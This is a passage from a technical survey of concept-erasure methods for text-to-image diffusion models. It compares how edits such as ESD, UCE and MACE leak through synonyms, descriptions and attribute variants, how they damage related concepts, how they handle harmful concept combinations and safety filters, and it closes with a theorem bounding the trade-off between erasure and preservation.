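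Relative to the unedited model, *CRCE*'s edit worked about equally well on fictional characters and objects. For characters, unlisted descriptions produced the character in 30.13% of pictures before the edit and 7.46% after it, which is 25% of the original rate. For objects, the rate after the edit was higher, at 26.31%, but this was still only 29% of the unedited model's rate.

### The cost to other synonyms

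With this baseline in place, Bui and colleagues erased five of the ten classes at once and kept the other five, in four different splits. Besides earlier methods, they tested their own, AGE, which chooses a replacement for each target during training:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{c_t}\;\lVert\epsilon_{\theta}(c_e)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(c_t)\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert\epsilon_{\theta}(c_t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(c_t)\rVert^2$$

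The minimization edits the generator to respond to the target $c_e$ as it previously responded to the replacement $c_t$, while keeping its response to $c_t$ the same. The maximization selects the replacement that makes this hardest. It avoids synonyms, because they would make the first term small, and favors close neighbors, because the edit disturbs them and this makes the second term large.

The table gives the share of pictures with the requested class among the classifier's five best guesses.

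| Edit | Erased classes, by name | Erased classes, by synonym | Kept classes, by name | Kept classes, by synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | 92.5% | 97.6% | 92.5% |
| ESD | 11.1% | 18.4% | 56.1% | 62.8% |
| UCE | 0.0% | 0.8% | 49.5% | 43.8% |
| MACE | 2.4% | 15.3% | 72.8% | 73.3% |
| AGE | 4.3% | 37.7% | 95.6% | 90.0% |

These results suggest that a weight edit can affect more than the target's name. UCE removed almost every trace of the erased classes, and ESD's erasure was only slightly weaker for synonyms than for names. Someone who wanted to remove a concept regardless of side effects could therefore come close while keeping the text encoder frozen.

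However, UCE also does a lot of damage to the classes it is supposed to keep. After UCE, fewer than half of the pictures requested by a synonym for a kept class showed that class, even though the ten classes have little in common. In a harder test with 25 erased concepts, UCE's model drew almost nothing it was supposed to keep, scoring 0.1%. AGE, by contrast, preserved almost everything and erased the names well, but more than a third of the pictures requested by a synonym for the target still showed it.

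### Damage stays close to the target

Bui and colleagues also measured which other concepts each erasure harmed. They chose 25 concepts in five groups (dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and devices), erased concepts one at a time, and generated 500 pictures of each of the 25 after every erasure. Erasing "English springer" sharply reduced the model's ability to draw the other four dog breeds but had little effect on most of the other concepts. The other erasures followed the same pattern, as did erasures in Stable Diffusion 2.1.

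The two exceptions were "oboe" and "bell cote" (a small structure for church bells), which the model drew worse after almost any erasure. The unedited model already drew them unreliably, so a small disturbance may have been enough to make it fail.

Erasing one concept could damage a second more than erasing the second damaged the first. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't explain this asymmetry by itself. Bui and colleagues also grouped classes that ResNet-50 confused with one another, so "close" here means visually similar, not necessarily close in CLIP's text embeddings.

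Locality helps preserve distant concepts, but synonyms and neighboring concepts are both close to the target. An edit for "garbage truck" that is broad enough to affect "refuse truck" may also affect "moving van".

The choice of replacement affects how far the damage spreads. Replacing a target with its own synonym did the least damage and erased the least. Replacing it with an unrelated concept did about as much damage as replacing it with an empty prompt. Using a close relative, such as one spaniel breed for another, gave the best preservation. A general term, which many erasure methods use, was not ideal because replacing "English springer" with "dog" still harmed other breeds.

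### Descriptions that never name the object

*EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) tested synonyms and descriptions on 79 everyday objects, along with celebrities, art styles, logos and unsafe content. For each object, ChatGPT wrote ten variants (synonyms and nicknames, such as "kitten" for "cat"), five short descriptions and five longer ones. The descriptions of a dog, for example, mention a wagging tail and a love of walks. The models made 30 pictures per prompt, and ML-Decoder, a classifier that can find several objects in one picture, checked them for the target.

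The descriptions are clear enough for people to understand. According to the supplement to *EMMA*, four native English speakers picked the right object from five options for every object description they saw.

Wei and colleagues report how often an erasure succeeded. Turned around, their results for Stable Diffusion 1.4 show how often the target still appeared:

| Edit | Name | Variants | Short descriptions | Long descriptions | Similar objects kept |
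|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.3% | 59.1% | 70.7% | 76.8% | 94.5% |
| ESD | 10.3% | 17.9% | 32.4% | 38.3% | 74.6% |
| UCE | 17.4% | 19.9% | 22.0% | 26.2% | 86.0% |
| MACE | 1.4% | 9.5% | 23.6% | 29.5% | 79.4% |

MACE is the best edit when the prompt names the concept, and UCE is the worst. On long descriptions, UCE does better than MACE, and it also keeps more of the similar objects. A developer who cared about descriptions would therefore choose UCE, but would choose MACE if they tested only the name.

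The unedited model draws the target less often from a variant than from a description, so the raw rates understate leakage from variants. Dividing each rate by the unedited model's rate corrects for this. MACE's leakage is then 1% for names, 16% for variants, 33% for short descriptions and 38% for long ones. ESD's rises from 11% to 50%. UCE's is 18% for names and about a third for the other three kinds of phrase.

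In this test, UCE removed about two thirds of the targets that descriptions used to produce, so the linear calculation seems to underestimate how far UCE reaches. Under that calculation, UCE should shift each of a description's vectors only slightly, because a description has no token for the object's name. Small shifts at many positions may add up, or the vectors in a description may overlap with the name more than expected.

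Descriptions are almost useless for testing whether a celebrity has been erased, because even the unedited model drew a recognizable likeness from only 4% of short descriptions and 7.5% of long ones. ESD, UCE and MACE produced no recognizable likeness for more than 97% of these prompts, but the unedited model produced none for 96% of the short ones.

### The same edits in five tests

Two other groups tested synonyms. Lu and colleagues erased each of ten object and animal classes and tried three synonyms per class. They generated 200 images from each prompt and classified them with CLIP. To test whether other concepts were preserved, they used only the nine remaining classes, which are easier to preserve than a target's closest neighbors.

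Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, chose harder neighbors, such as tigers and cheetahs when the target was "cat". They used Gemini Flash, a language model, to write at least ten prompts per concept, from simple to elaborate. They then made ten pictures from each prompt and again used CLIP to evaluate them.

The next table compares the results. The first number in each cell is the share of pictures that still showed the target when the prompt used a synonym or another phrase for it. The second is the share of pictures that still matched the prompt when it was for a different concept.

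| Test | Judge | ESD | UCE | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CRCE* | Qwen2-VL | 40% / 70% | 8% / 15% | 9% / 69% |
| Bui and colleagues | ResNet-50, five guesses | 18% / 56% | 1% / 50% | 15% / 73% |
| Wei and colleagues | ML-Decoder | 18% / 75% | 20% / 86% | 10% / 79% |
| Lu and colleagues | CLIP | 32% / 97% | 23% / 98% | 11% / 97% |
| Amara and colleagues | CLIP | 51% / 66% | 68% / 83% | 38% / 66% |

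MACE leaks less than ESD in all five tests and preserves other concepts about as well or better. This result is more trustworthy than any single number in the table because five groups, using four different judges, agree on it.

UCE's results vary widely between tests, with leakage ranging from 1% to 68%. In the two tests where it leaks least, it also damages other concepts the most, while in the other three it preserves more than 80% of them. The simplest explanation is that the groups applied UCE at different effective strengths. Their set-ups do differ. Wei and colleagues replaced each object with a more general term, Amara and colleagues used an empty prompt, and Bui and colleagues erased five classes at once. But nobody has varied these choices one at a time, and it remains unexplained why UCE kept 15% of similar objects in one test and 86% in another.

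Averages also hide large differences between targets. In Lu and colleagues' test, after erasure with UCE, synonyms of "cat" still produced a cat in 3% of pictures, while synonyms of "airplane" still produced an airplane in 50%.

All five comparisons use Stable Diffusion 1.4, so they don't show how synonyms fare in generators with T5 or a language model as the encoder.

### Listing the phrasings in advance

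A developer could respond to these results by erasing many phrases that ask for the target instead of a single word. Most lists of such phrases now come from language models, which can easily write hundreds of them. No list can cover every way to describe a horse, so the method also has to work on phrases that the list leaves out.

*CRCE* offers the cleanest measurement of this because it includes plain ESD as a control. ESD uses neither the training phrases nor the test phrases, and it leaked on 37.7% and 39.9% of their pictures, respectively, so the two sets are about equally hard. After training with the list, leakage fell to 12.8% for listed phrases and 26.3% for unlisted ones. Training therefore cut leakage by 25 percentage points for listed phrases and by about half as much for unlisted ones. These figures come from the most favorable of the sixteen settings.

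The weights matter too. When the researchers gave every phrase the same weight, leakage on unlisted phrases was 36%, close to plain ESD.

Pham, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *A Concept is More Than a Word*, propose to erase a whole distribution of prompts. Their method, Diversified Unlearning, is an addition to existing edits. GPT-5 writes contexts for the target, and the edit trains on pairs that share a context:

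$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{k}\,\lVert\epsilon_\theta(k+c_e)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(k+c_a)\rVert^2$$

Here $k$ is a context such as "waving", $c_e$ is the target and $c_a$ is its replacement. For a named actor, the generator would learn to respond to "a photo of [the actor] waving" as it used to respond to "a photo of a man waving". The list varies the scene around the name but includes no synonyms for it.

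This difference shows up in the results for Mario, the video game character. Pham and colleagues added their contexts to AP, an earlier edit. A vision-language model then rated how much the new pictures resembled him. On a benchmark with five levels of prompt complexity, the score fell by about a third, from 12.70 to 8.60 out of 100. On prompts that never mention his name, it fell by only 11%, from 38.13 to 33.75. Training on many scenes with the name did little to reduce the resemblance on prompts without it. With UCE, the method made Mario more recognizable on the main benchmark, raising the score from 21.78 to 26.58.

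More variety does not always improve erasure. When Pham and colleagues erased an actor using contexts of increasing detail, moderately detailed contexts worked best, and the most detailed ones weakened the erasure. They suggest that a busy scene obscures the signal from the name.

Chen and colleagues got more encouraging results with an edit at CLIP's end marker. On benchmark prompts that were not in the training list, the edit worked much better with 20 synonyms than with one. Unlike Pham and colleagues, they varied the word for the concept as well as the sentence around it. This may be why their list generalized better, but the two studies also used different targets and edits.

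Erasing a list of coreferent phrases can damage other concepts. *CRCE* describes an erasure of the Joker whose list included "Gotham City antagonist". Afterwards the model could no longer draw Batman properly, because it associates Batman closely with Gotham City. Each coreferent phrase has its own semantic neighborhood, so erasing a longer list affects more neighborhoods.

Language models can also put a phrase on the wrong list. AGE picks its replacements from a vocabulary, and Bui and colleagues tried one that ChatGPT wrote, made up of objects similar to the target but distinct from it. For "church", AGE then selected "chapel", "altar room" and "shrine". With this vocabulary, the classifier ranked the erased classes among its five best guesses in 58% of pictures, compared with 7% with a standard list of object classes.

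Listing neighbors to protect can bring the erased concept back. Amara and colleagues erased "cat" and added similar animals, such as tigers and panthers, one at a time to the list of concepts to keep. The pictures of these animals improved, but the model gradually began to generate cats again. The linear calculation for UCE predicted this effect. Amara and colleagues show it only with example pictures, so it is unclear how often it happens.

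Erasing a concept's paraphrases along with it doesn't have to make the remaining pictures worse. When Amara and colleagues erased a target and its paraphrases together, pictures of similar concepts scored 78.3 on a scale where higher scores mean fewer visible distortions. Those pictures scored 71.9 when they erased only the target and 71.4 when they erased it together with unrelated concepts.

### Errors by the judge

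All of these percentages depend on a program that classifies what each picture shows. An edited model often produces blurred, distorted or half-formed objects, which are harder to classify than those in ordinary pictures.

The supplement to *EMMA* measured how much harder. Its researchers erased four objects (bicycle, backpack, cat and fire hydrant) with ESD, UCE and MACE. They labeled 50 pictures by hand for each combination of object and edit. They then compared the set of objects that each program found, $P$, with the set that people had found, $H$:

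$$\text{agreement}=\frac{|P\cap H|}{|P\cup H|}$$

If a picture shows a person, a handbag and a backpack, and the program reports these three plus a suitcase, the agreement is 3/4.

| Judge | Unedited model | Edited models, average |
|---|---|---|
| ML-Decoder | 0.970 | 0.678 |
| ShareGPT4V | 1.000 | 0.368 |
| CLIP | 0.965 | 0.507 |

The drop is large, but the edits may not have caused all of it. The unedited model's pictures came only from prompts that name the object, while the edited models' pictures also came from descriptions, which tend to produce busier scenes. The measure also counts every object in the picture, so an agreement of 0.5 doesn't mean CLIP misses half of the leaked cats.

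A simple model shows how such errors distort a leakage rate. Suppose a judge recognizes the target in a fraction $s$ of the pictures that show it and wrongly reports it in a fraction $f$ of the others. If the true leakage is $p$, the measured rate is

$$r=s\,p+f(1-p),\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{r-f}{s-f}$$

Suppose the judge detects 90% of true targets and wrongly flags 5% of other pictures ($s=0.9$ and $f=0.05$, both invented values). A measured rate of 8.4% then corresponds to true leakage of 4%, and a measured rate of 26.3% to 25%. If edited pictures are so distorted that $s$ falls to 0.6, the measured 26.3% corresponds to 39%. As leakage rises, the main source of error shifts from false alarms to missed targets. The small difference between UCE's 8.40% and MACE's 9.05% in *CRCE* therefore means little. The gap between MACE's 9% and ESD's 40% is much harder to attribute to the judge's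 errors, unless those errors differ greatly between the two edits.

Using CLIP as both encoder and judge creates another problem. The judge compares the finished picture with the embedding of a class name, which comes from the same kind of text encoder as the prompt's embedding. If the embeddings of "dog" and "cat" are hard to tell apart, an edit may confuse the two animals, and the judge may be least reliable on those pictures. The result also depends on the list of possible answers, because a judge that must choose one of ten class names will assign one even to a gray texture.

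CLIP is still accurate on clear pictures. In Lu and colleagues' test, it recognized 98.6% of the unedited model's pictures of the ten classes. Amara and colleagues also checked their results with Gecko, a method in which a vision-language model answers questions about each picture. Across four targets, scores for concepts that should have been preserved fell by 3.4 points after UCE and 9.8 after MACE. CLIP scores also showed that UCE preserved more in their test. Eleven people who compared pairs of pictures preferred the unedited model's pictures of similar concepts to UCE's, mainly because the unedited model's had better quality and fewer distortions. Checking only whether the right animal is present therefore misses part of the collateral damage.

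## Tests with subclasses, attributes and combinations

Synonym tests cover different names for the same concept, but concepts also contain other concepts. A red car is a car, and a car is a vehicle, so someone who erases "vehicle" expects red cars to disappear too.

### Vehicle, car, red car

*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) introduces SEE, a benchmark built around this kind of hierarchy. SEE sorts 79 everyday objects from MS-COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, into 11 superclasses such as "vehicle" and "animal". Each object in turn has variants that combine a size (small, medium or large), a color (red, green or blue) and a material (wooden, rubber or metallic). A prompt can omit any of these attributes, so each object has $4^3=64$ prompts, from "car" to "small red wooden car". The whole benchmark has $64\times79=5{,}056$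 prompts.

Erasing a concept should also erase everything below it in this hierarchy, and nothing else. Erasing "vehicle" should remove eight kinds of vehicle and all their variants, a total of 512 prompts. Erasing "red car" should not affect blue cars or red buses. Saha and colleagues call the target and everything below it the erase set, and everything else the preserve set.

An edit that depends only on distance can't follow this rule, because cosine similarity is the same in both directions. In UCE's formula with no preserve list and vectors of length one, erasing "vehicle" shifts "car" by the same share as erasing "car" shifts "vehicle". But erasing "vehicle" should shift "car" completely, while erasing "car" should barely shift "vehicle", since a model without cars should still draw a bus when someone asks for a vehicle.

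Saha and colleagues tested six methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Four (UCE, RECE, MACE and ESD) also appear in the synonym tests. The other two are SPM, which adds small trained adapters, and AdvUnlearn, which trains against inputs chosen to make the erased concept reappear. Each model made four pictures per prompt, or 20,224 in total. The table gives the share of cases in which CLIP recognized the concept. Three vision-language models gave results within about three percentage points of CLIP's. The last column comes from a separate test of attributes, described below.

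| Edit | Erase set | Preserve set | Target's attribute on another object |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7% | 92.2% | 35.0% |
| UCE | 30.0% | 66.9% | 52.1% |
| RECE | 23.1% | 57.6% | 57.3% |
| MACE | 28.7% | 55.5% | 58.9% |
| SPM | 34.4% | 53.3% | 61.1% |
| ESD | 32.8% | 53.9% | 60.9% |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7% | 54.9% | 60.0% |

After erasure, the models still generated the target for 23% to 34% of the prompts in the erase set. Results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 were nearly the same.

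The losses in the preserve set are surprisingly large. Even UCE's model failed on a third of it, although most of the set is unrelated to the target and several earlier tests found distant objects almost intact. The attributes may be the reason, because erasure can harm results on complicated prompts much more than on simple ones. Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026), in *Erasure or Erosion?*, erased explicit content from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested the model on harmless prompts. On prompts for a single object, its score of 0.93 was unchanged after UCE and fell only to 0.90 after ESD or MACE. On prompts for two objects, it fell from 0.35 to 0.27 after UCE and to 0.24 after ESD or MACE.

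### Added attributes weaken the edit

Saha and colleagues measured the distance between two prompts by the cosine similarity of their CLIP text embeddings and by the number of attributes to add, drop or change to turn one prompt into the other. "Car" is one attribute away from "red car" and three away from "small red wooden car".

By both measures, the target reappeared more often as prompts in the erase set moved further from its name. Models edited to erase "bird", for example, drew no bird for the plain name but still drew one for "red bird". In the preserve set, the edits did the most damage to the concepts closest to the target. Models edited to erase "blue couch" could no longer draw a blue chair. When the target was "cup", the four methods with reported results reduced cups to 8–10% of pictures, but they also reduced wine glasses from 91% to 41–47%.

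Adding "red" brings back the bird probably because it weakens the edit's effect on the word "bird". In CLIP, the vector at "bird" depends on the words before it, so "red" changes that vector and probably makes the edit shift it proportionally less. In *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Lee, Mai and colleagues (2025) report two findings that support this explanation. The change in the keys and values grew with a word's cosine similarity to the target. They also blended the weights of an original and an edited model. For many concepts, the picture stayed the same over a wide range of blends, and then the target abruptly disappeared. If erasure has a threshold like this, a slightly smaller shift could be enough for "red bird" to produce a bird again.

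Some objects look easier to erase than they are because the unedited model often fails to draw them. Saha and colleagues list "fork", "bed" and "toaster" as the easiest targets and "car", "couch" and "teddy bear" as the hardest. But the unedited model produced a recognizable result for only about 38% of the prompts for the easy three, compared with more than 95% for the hard three. Relative to these baselines, UCE left 25% of the forks and 36% of the cars, while RECE left 35% and 71%.

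### Erasing a category by its name

Erasing a superclass had little effect on its members. CLIP recognized a vehicle in 95.7% of the pictures made from prompts for cars, bicycles, boats and their variants before "vehicle" was erased, and in 91.6% to 95.4% afterwards, depending on the method. In seven of the eleven superclasses, the figure stayed above 80% for all six methods. The lowest results, for "kitchen" and "indoor", were between 57% and 66%.

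Some of these labels don't name a kind of thing. SEE's "outdoor" superclass consists of traffic lights, fire hydrants, stop signs, parking meters and benches, and hardly anyone who erased "outdoor" would mean to remove those objects. But "vehicle", "animal", "food" and "furniture" are ordinary words for their members, and the figure never fell below 87% for these four.

One possible cause is that Stable Diffusion only loosely connects a category word with its members. Baryshnikov and Ryabinin (2023), in *Hypernymy Understanding Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models via WordNet Hierarchy*, measured this connection for categories from WordNet, a database of English words that records which things are kinds of which others. They generated 32 pictures from each category's name, and an image classifier estimated the probability that each picture showed one of the category's members. A category's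 score is the average of these probabilities, so a perfect score is 1. Stable Diffusion 1.4 averaged 0.329 across categories, and the best of the five models tested, all from 2023 or earlier, averaged 0.352. These averages include obscure categories, so "vehicle" may score higher.

Baryshnikov and Ryabinin also scored how well the pictures cover the different members of a category. Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored highest of the five models, at only 0.256 out of 1. Low coverage would limit a method like ESD, which trains on pictures the model generates from the target's name. If "vehicle" mostly produces cars, the training will have little effect on bicycles.

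The alternative is to erase the members by name. *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (2026) uses a language model to group the targets under a common parent, such as "person" for a list of celebrities, and trains one shared set of parameters for each group. This saves parameters, but someone still has to list the members.

### Erasing the variants one by one

Saha and colleagues also tried such lists, erasing the variants of targets such as "couch" and "teddy bear" either in a single edit or one after another. The single edit often left couches and bears in the pictures, even when it covered all 63 variants. Erasing the variants one by one worked much better.

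UCE's formula doesn't predict this difference. Suppose $n$ variants have nearly the same vector and the output for the replacement stays fixed. A single edit covering all $n$ variants then applies $n/(n+\lambda)$ of the full correction to that vector, and $n$ separate edits apply $1-\left(\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\right)^n$ of it. With $\lambda=0.1$, both fractions exceed 99% once $n$ reaches 10, so both strategies should succeed.

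A likelier explanation is that repeated edits do more general damage. Lee and colleagues erased 12 styles or objects from a version of Stable Diffusion using two training-based methods. When they erased the concepts one after another, the targets stayed erased, but the model quickly lost other concepts, and after 12 erasures it produced no meaningful images. Erasing the same concepts together preserved much more. Even with the same number of training steps, the weights moved further from their original values with each separate erasure, while joint erasure kept that distance nearly constant.

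For the comparison between single and repeated edits, Saha and colleagues report only how often the target appeared and give no figures for the preserve set. A badly damaged model would also fail to draw couches, so the advantage of erasing variants one by one may come partly or wholly from general damage to the model.

### Attributes that move to another object

The last column of the SEE table comes from prompts that name two objects and give the target an attribute, such as "an image of a wooden bench and a bird". After "bench" was erased, some pictures showed a wooden bird. The attribute appeared on the other object in 35% of cases in the unedited model and in 52% to 61% after erasure. Saha and colleagues call this attribute leakage, which is different from leakage of the target.

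The rates were highest for size, but size already appeared on the wrong object in 55% of the unedited model's pictures. The rate for color rose the most in three of the four methods with separate figures, for example from 20% to 50% with UCE.

This could happen because the edit damages the model's general ability to attach attributes to the right objects, or because the word "wooden" has nothing left to describe once the bench is gone. Komaei Koma and colleagues' results help separate these explanations, because their prompts didn't contain the erased target. On one benchmark, scores for matching colors to objects fell by 27% after ESD and 26% after MACE, but by only 2% after UCE. The missing bench is therefore the more likely cause for UCE, while ESD and MACE probably do general damage as well. The comparison isn't exact, because the two studies erased different targets.

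SEE's judges may also be lenient. They found the target with its attribute in about 92% of the unedited model's two-object pictures. On GenEval, one of the benchmarks that Komaei Koma and colleagues used, the same model scored only 0.71 for colors and 0.35 for drawing two objects together.

Attention maps show how strongly each part of the picture draws on a given word, which gives a partial view of what happens inside the generator. In the bench example, attention to "wooden" moved from the bench to the bird. Saha and colleagues also measured how widely attention to the target's name spread over the picture. Attention stayed concentrated when an erasure succeeded, but scattered over the background when it failed and the object still appeared. Methods that left more of the target also had more scattered attention.

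The opposite happens in an unedited model, where attention to a word is concentrated if its object appears and scattered if it doesn't. One possible reason is that a failed edit breaks the link between the word "horse" and the horse's place in the picture, while other positions in the embedding, such as the end markers, still supply the horse. The maps alone can't confirm this because they show where attention goes, not what causes the horse to appear.

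### When two harmless concepts make the target

In all these tests, the target is an object or a kind of object. A harder case is a target that exists only when two acceptable things appear together. For example, if a company's logo combines a horse with a crown, erasing the logo should leave the model able to draw horses and crowns.

The algebra of weight edits shows why this is difficult. Alshehri and colleagues' way of splitting a phrase's embedding gives

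$$m=\alpha a+\omega b+t_\perp$$

for the parts $a$ and $b$ and a remainder $t_\perp$ at right angles to both. An edit that protects both parts exactly has $\Delta W a=0$ and $\Delta W b=0$, so

$$\Delta W m=\Delta W\,t_\perp$$

The edit can act only on the remainder, which is the part of CLIP's encoding of the phrase that isn't the sum of the encodings of the phrase's parts. If the remainder were zero, the edit would do nothing. The remainder isn't zero, but it has little influence on which pictures match a phrase. This limit applies only to linear edits of the keys and values. Training the whole generator could do better, because its response to two concepts together doesn't have to be the sum of its responses to each.

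Nie, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Concept Combinations from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, designed such a method, COGFD. One of their examples is "a cat in sketch style", where the model should keep both cats and sketches. A language model first lists other combinations with the same theme and breaks each into its parts. The generator then trains on

$$L=\alpha\,e^{-D(m)}+(1-\alpha)\,e^{\sum_i D(c_i)}$$

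where $D(p)$ measures how far the edited generator's predictions for prompt $p$ differ from the original's. The first term rewards changes to the combination $m$, and the second penalizes changes to its parts $c_i$. $D$ covers only the early denoising steps, where the main shapes form. When Nie and colleagues used late steps instead, the combination largely survived.

The tests covered 100 combinations of an object and a painting style in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Training with each method continued until a classifier recognized neither the object nor the style in pictures of the target combination. The table shows how well the model could still draw the object and the style in other pictures.

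| Edit | Same object in other styles | Same style on other objects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| COGFD | 93.7% | 92.2% |
| UCE | 87.3% | 73.1% |
| Concept Ablation | 80.9% | 71.8% |
| ESD | 47.5% | 41.1% |

COGFD's results show that training can separate a combination from its parts fairly well, at least for an object and a style. But the stopping rule was stricter than necessary. A cat in another style would be an acceptable response to a request for a cat sketch, but the rule required the models to produce neither a cat nor a sketch.

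### TwoHamsters and harmful combinations

*When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies individually harmless concepts that become offensive or dangerous when combined. Its benchmark, TwoHamsters, has about 20,000 prompts built around 51 such pairs. A picture counts as a failure only if it shows both concepts and a trained classifier labels it harmful.

Nine ways of suppressing harmful combinations were tested in SDXL, using the ten pairs with the most prompts. Two of the nine changed only the prompt. With no suppression, SDXL did not produce the harmful combination for 22.75% of the prompts. The best method, KSCU, raised that share to 44.62%, so more than half of the prompts still produced it. COGFD reached 37.57%, no better than an edit that was not designed for combinations.

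Most of KSCU's gain came from pictures that no longer showed both concepts. If $u$ is the share of pictures with both concepts and $d$ is the share of those that are harmless anyway, the share of prompts without the harmful combination is

$$1-u(1-d)$$

KSCU lowered $u$ from 81% to 61% and raised $d$ from 6% to 13%. The fall in $u$ accounts for about four fifths of the improvement, but this share is approximate because the published figures are averages over pairs. In the logo example, an edit of this kind would mostly work by dropping the horse or the crown. It would also spoil a harmless picture of a horse near a crown.

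The losses elsewhere were uneven. With KSCU, success on single-concept prompts fell from 95.9% to 91.3%. On prompts for pairs that had no concept in common with the erased pair, the share of images showing both requested concepts fell from 88.5% to 71.4%. All nine methods scored between 67% and 78% on these pairs. But the pairs came from the benchmark's own harmful combinations, so these scores measure how far an edit spreads more than how much useful ability it destroys.

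Better generators are more likely to produce the harmful combination. With Stable Diffusion 1.4, 58.5% of prompts did not produce it, largely because the model drew both concepts in only 49% of pictures. FLUX.1 drew both in 99% of pictures, and only 1.6% of prompts did not produce the harmful combination. With GPT-image-2, a 2026 model available through an online service, 16% of prompts did not produce it.

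Zhang and colleagues also looked for the harmful meaning in CLIP's image embeddings. On a two-dimensional map of these embeddings, pictures of the combinations lay near or between the clusters of their harmless parts and did not form a separate harmful cluster. Such maps distort distances, but direct comparisons of cosine similarity supported the same conclusion. The pictures were close to descriptions of the parts and did not align strongly with descriptions of the harm.

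There may therefore be no single region that an edit could remove. Innocent pictures of both things together would probably also lie between the two clusters. However, this evidence comes from pictures, and prompt embeddings could be arranged differently, especially in T5 or a language model.

### A word, a category or a relation

"Erase this concept" means something different in each of these tests:

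| What the target is | Example | What should disappear | What should stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A word for an object | "Car" | Red cars, small wooden cars | Buses, trucks |
| A category | "Vehicle" | Cars, bicycles, boats | Traffic lights |
| A relation | A logo with a horse and a crown | The logo | Horses, crowns, a horse near a crown |

Pham and colleagues describe a keyword as a point estimate of a concept, a single sample from the many ways of expressing it. That description fits "car" well, because its variants surround a central point and a better edit could cover more of the area around it. A category such as "vehicle" is spread over many of these areas, and its name may lie far from some of them. Someone also has to decide what the category includes. In SEE, for example, furniture includes toilets and potted plants.

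A relation depends on two things appearing together in a certain way, and often on what viewers associate with them, so it has no semantic neighborhood of its own in this sense. Covering more synonyms of "horse" or "crown" would only make the edit more damaging.

### Whether combinations are a job for filters

There is a good case for treating harmful combinations as a problem for filters and policy, and for not judging erasure by them. Each part of such a combination is legitimate, and the meaning of the whole can change as new memes and associations appear. A filter can also check the whole scene in the finished picture, and updating it is easier than editing the generator again.

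Existing filters are a weak substitute. Stable Diffusion's own safety filter caught none of FLUX.1's pictures of harmful combinations, and two more general image filters caught 47% and 53%. A filter that reads the prompt caught 83%, and adding one of the image filters raised this to 92%.

That last result came with many false alarms. The published scores imply that about 921 of every 1,000 test pictures were harmful and 79 were harmless. The combined filter flagged about 848 of the harmful pictures and 28 (35%) of the harmless ones.

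Training filters for the task helps, but less so on new combinations. Zhang and colleagues trained two image filters on TwoHamsters. The filters caught 91% and 85% of harmful pictures when the test included pairs from the training set, but 68% and 70% on unseen pairs. These results are more promising than those of the edits to SDXL, which failed on more than half of the prompts even for pairs they were supposed to erase. The reply is therefore reasonable for combinations whose harm depends on social context, as long as nobody has removed the filter.

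The reply is less convincing when the combination simply describes an ordinary target. Nie and colleagues point out that after "Superman" has been erased from a model, it may still draw someone like him from a man, blue tights and a red cape. Each part is harmless and should stay, but together they make up the character the edit was supposed to remove.

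## A proof that robust erasure damages related concepts

Almost every edit in the tests so far leaked, damaged other concepts, or did both. Wang and colleagues argue that no method can completely avoid both failures if the generator represents the target and other concepts in overlapping regions. They support this with a theorem and a comparison of thirteen methods.

### Regions, overlap and two errors

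The theorem concerns vectors inside the generator. For a prompt $p$, $\Phi_\theta(p)$ is the output of one cross-attention layer at one denoising step, averaged over the picture. The original model is $\theta$ and the edited one is $\hat\theta$.

The region of a concept, $R_c$, contains the vectors of all prompts from which the original model draws that concept. Wang and colleagues widen each region to $R_c^{(\rho)}$, which includes every point within a distance $\rho$ of it. The overlap coefficient of a target $u$ is then

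$$\kappa=\frac{\text{vol}\left(R_u^{(\rho)}\cap\bigcup_{c\neq u}R_c^{(\rho)}\right)}{\text{vol}\left(R_u^{(\rho)}\right)}$$

If $\kappa$ is 0.8 for "horse", other concepts also occupy 80% of the horse region.

The erasure error $\varepsilon$ is the highest probability with which any prompt still produces the target. A single prompt that gives a horse half the time therefore makes $\varepsilon$ at least 0.5, however well the edit works elsewhere. The preservation error $\gamma$ limits how far the edit moves the vectors of other concepts on average:

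$$\mathbb{E}_{p}\,\lVert\Phi_{\hat\theta}(p)-\Phi_\theta(p)\rVert<\gamma$$

The average covers prompts for all the other concepts, with equal weight for each concept.

### From two assumptions to the bound

The smoothness assumption limits how quickly pictures can change. If $g(\theta,p)$ is the probability that model $\theta$ draws the target from prompt $p$, there is a constant $L$ such that

$$|g(\theta',p)-g(\theta'',p')|\le L\,\lVert\Phi_{\theta'}(p)-\Phi_{\theta''}(p')\rVert$$

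for any two prompts and for either model. The displacement assumption is that a robust erasure moves every vector in the target's region by at least some distance $\Delta>0$.

The proof has three steps:

1. A prompt that always produced a horse may now do so with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$. The probability falls by at least $1-\varepsilon$, so by smoothness the vector has to move by at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$.
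2. Other concepts share a fraction $\kappa$ of the horse region. Their prompts in the shared part have to move by at least the same distance.
3. Averaging over all prompts for other concepts gives

$$\gamma\ge\frac{\kappa(1-\varepsilon)}{L}$$

If $\kappa$ is above zero, $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma$ can't both be zero.

To estimate $L$, Wang and colleagues varied the wording of prompts for the unedited model and compared the change in a concept's probability with the distance its vector moved. The probability never changed by more than 0.174 per unit of distance. With this value and $\varepsilon=0.05$, each horse vector must move by at least $0.95/0.174=5.5$. They estimate that $\kappa$ is 0.81 for "horse", so $\gamma$ is at least 4.4. For "castle", with $\kappa=0.27$, $\gamma$ is at least 1.5.

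The bound also limits how fully an edit can erase a concept when the damage to other concepts is capped. If an edit meant to erase "horse" can move other concepts by at most 2 on average, then $\varepsilon\ge1-0.174\times2/0.81=0.57$, so some prompt would still produce a horse more than half the time.

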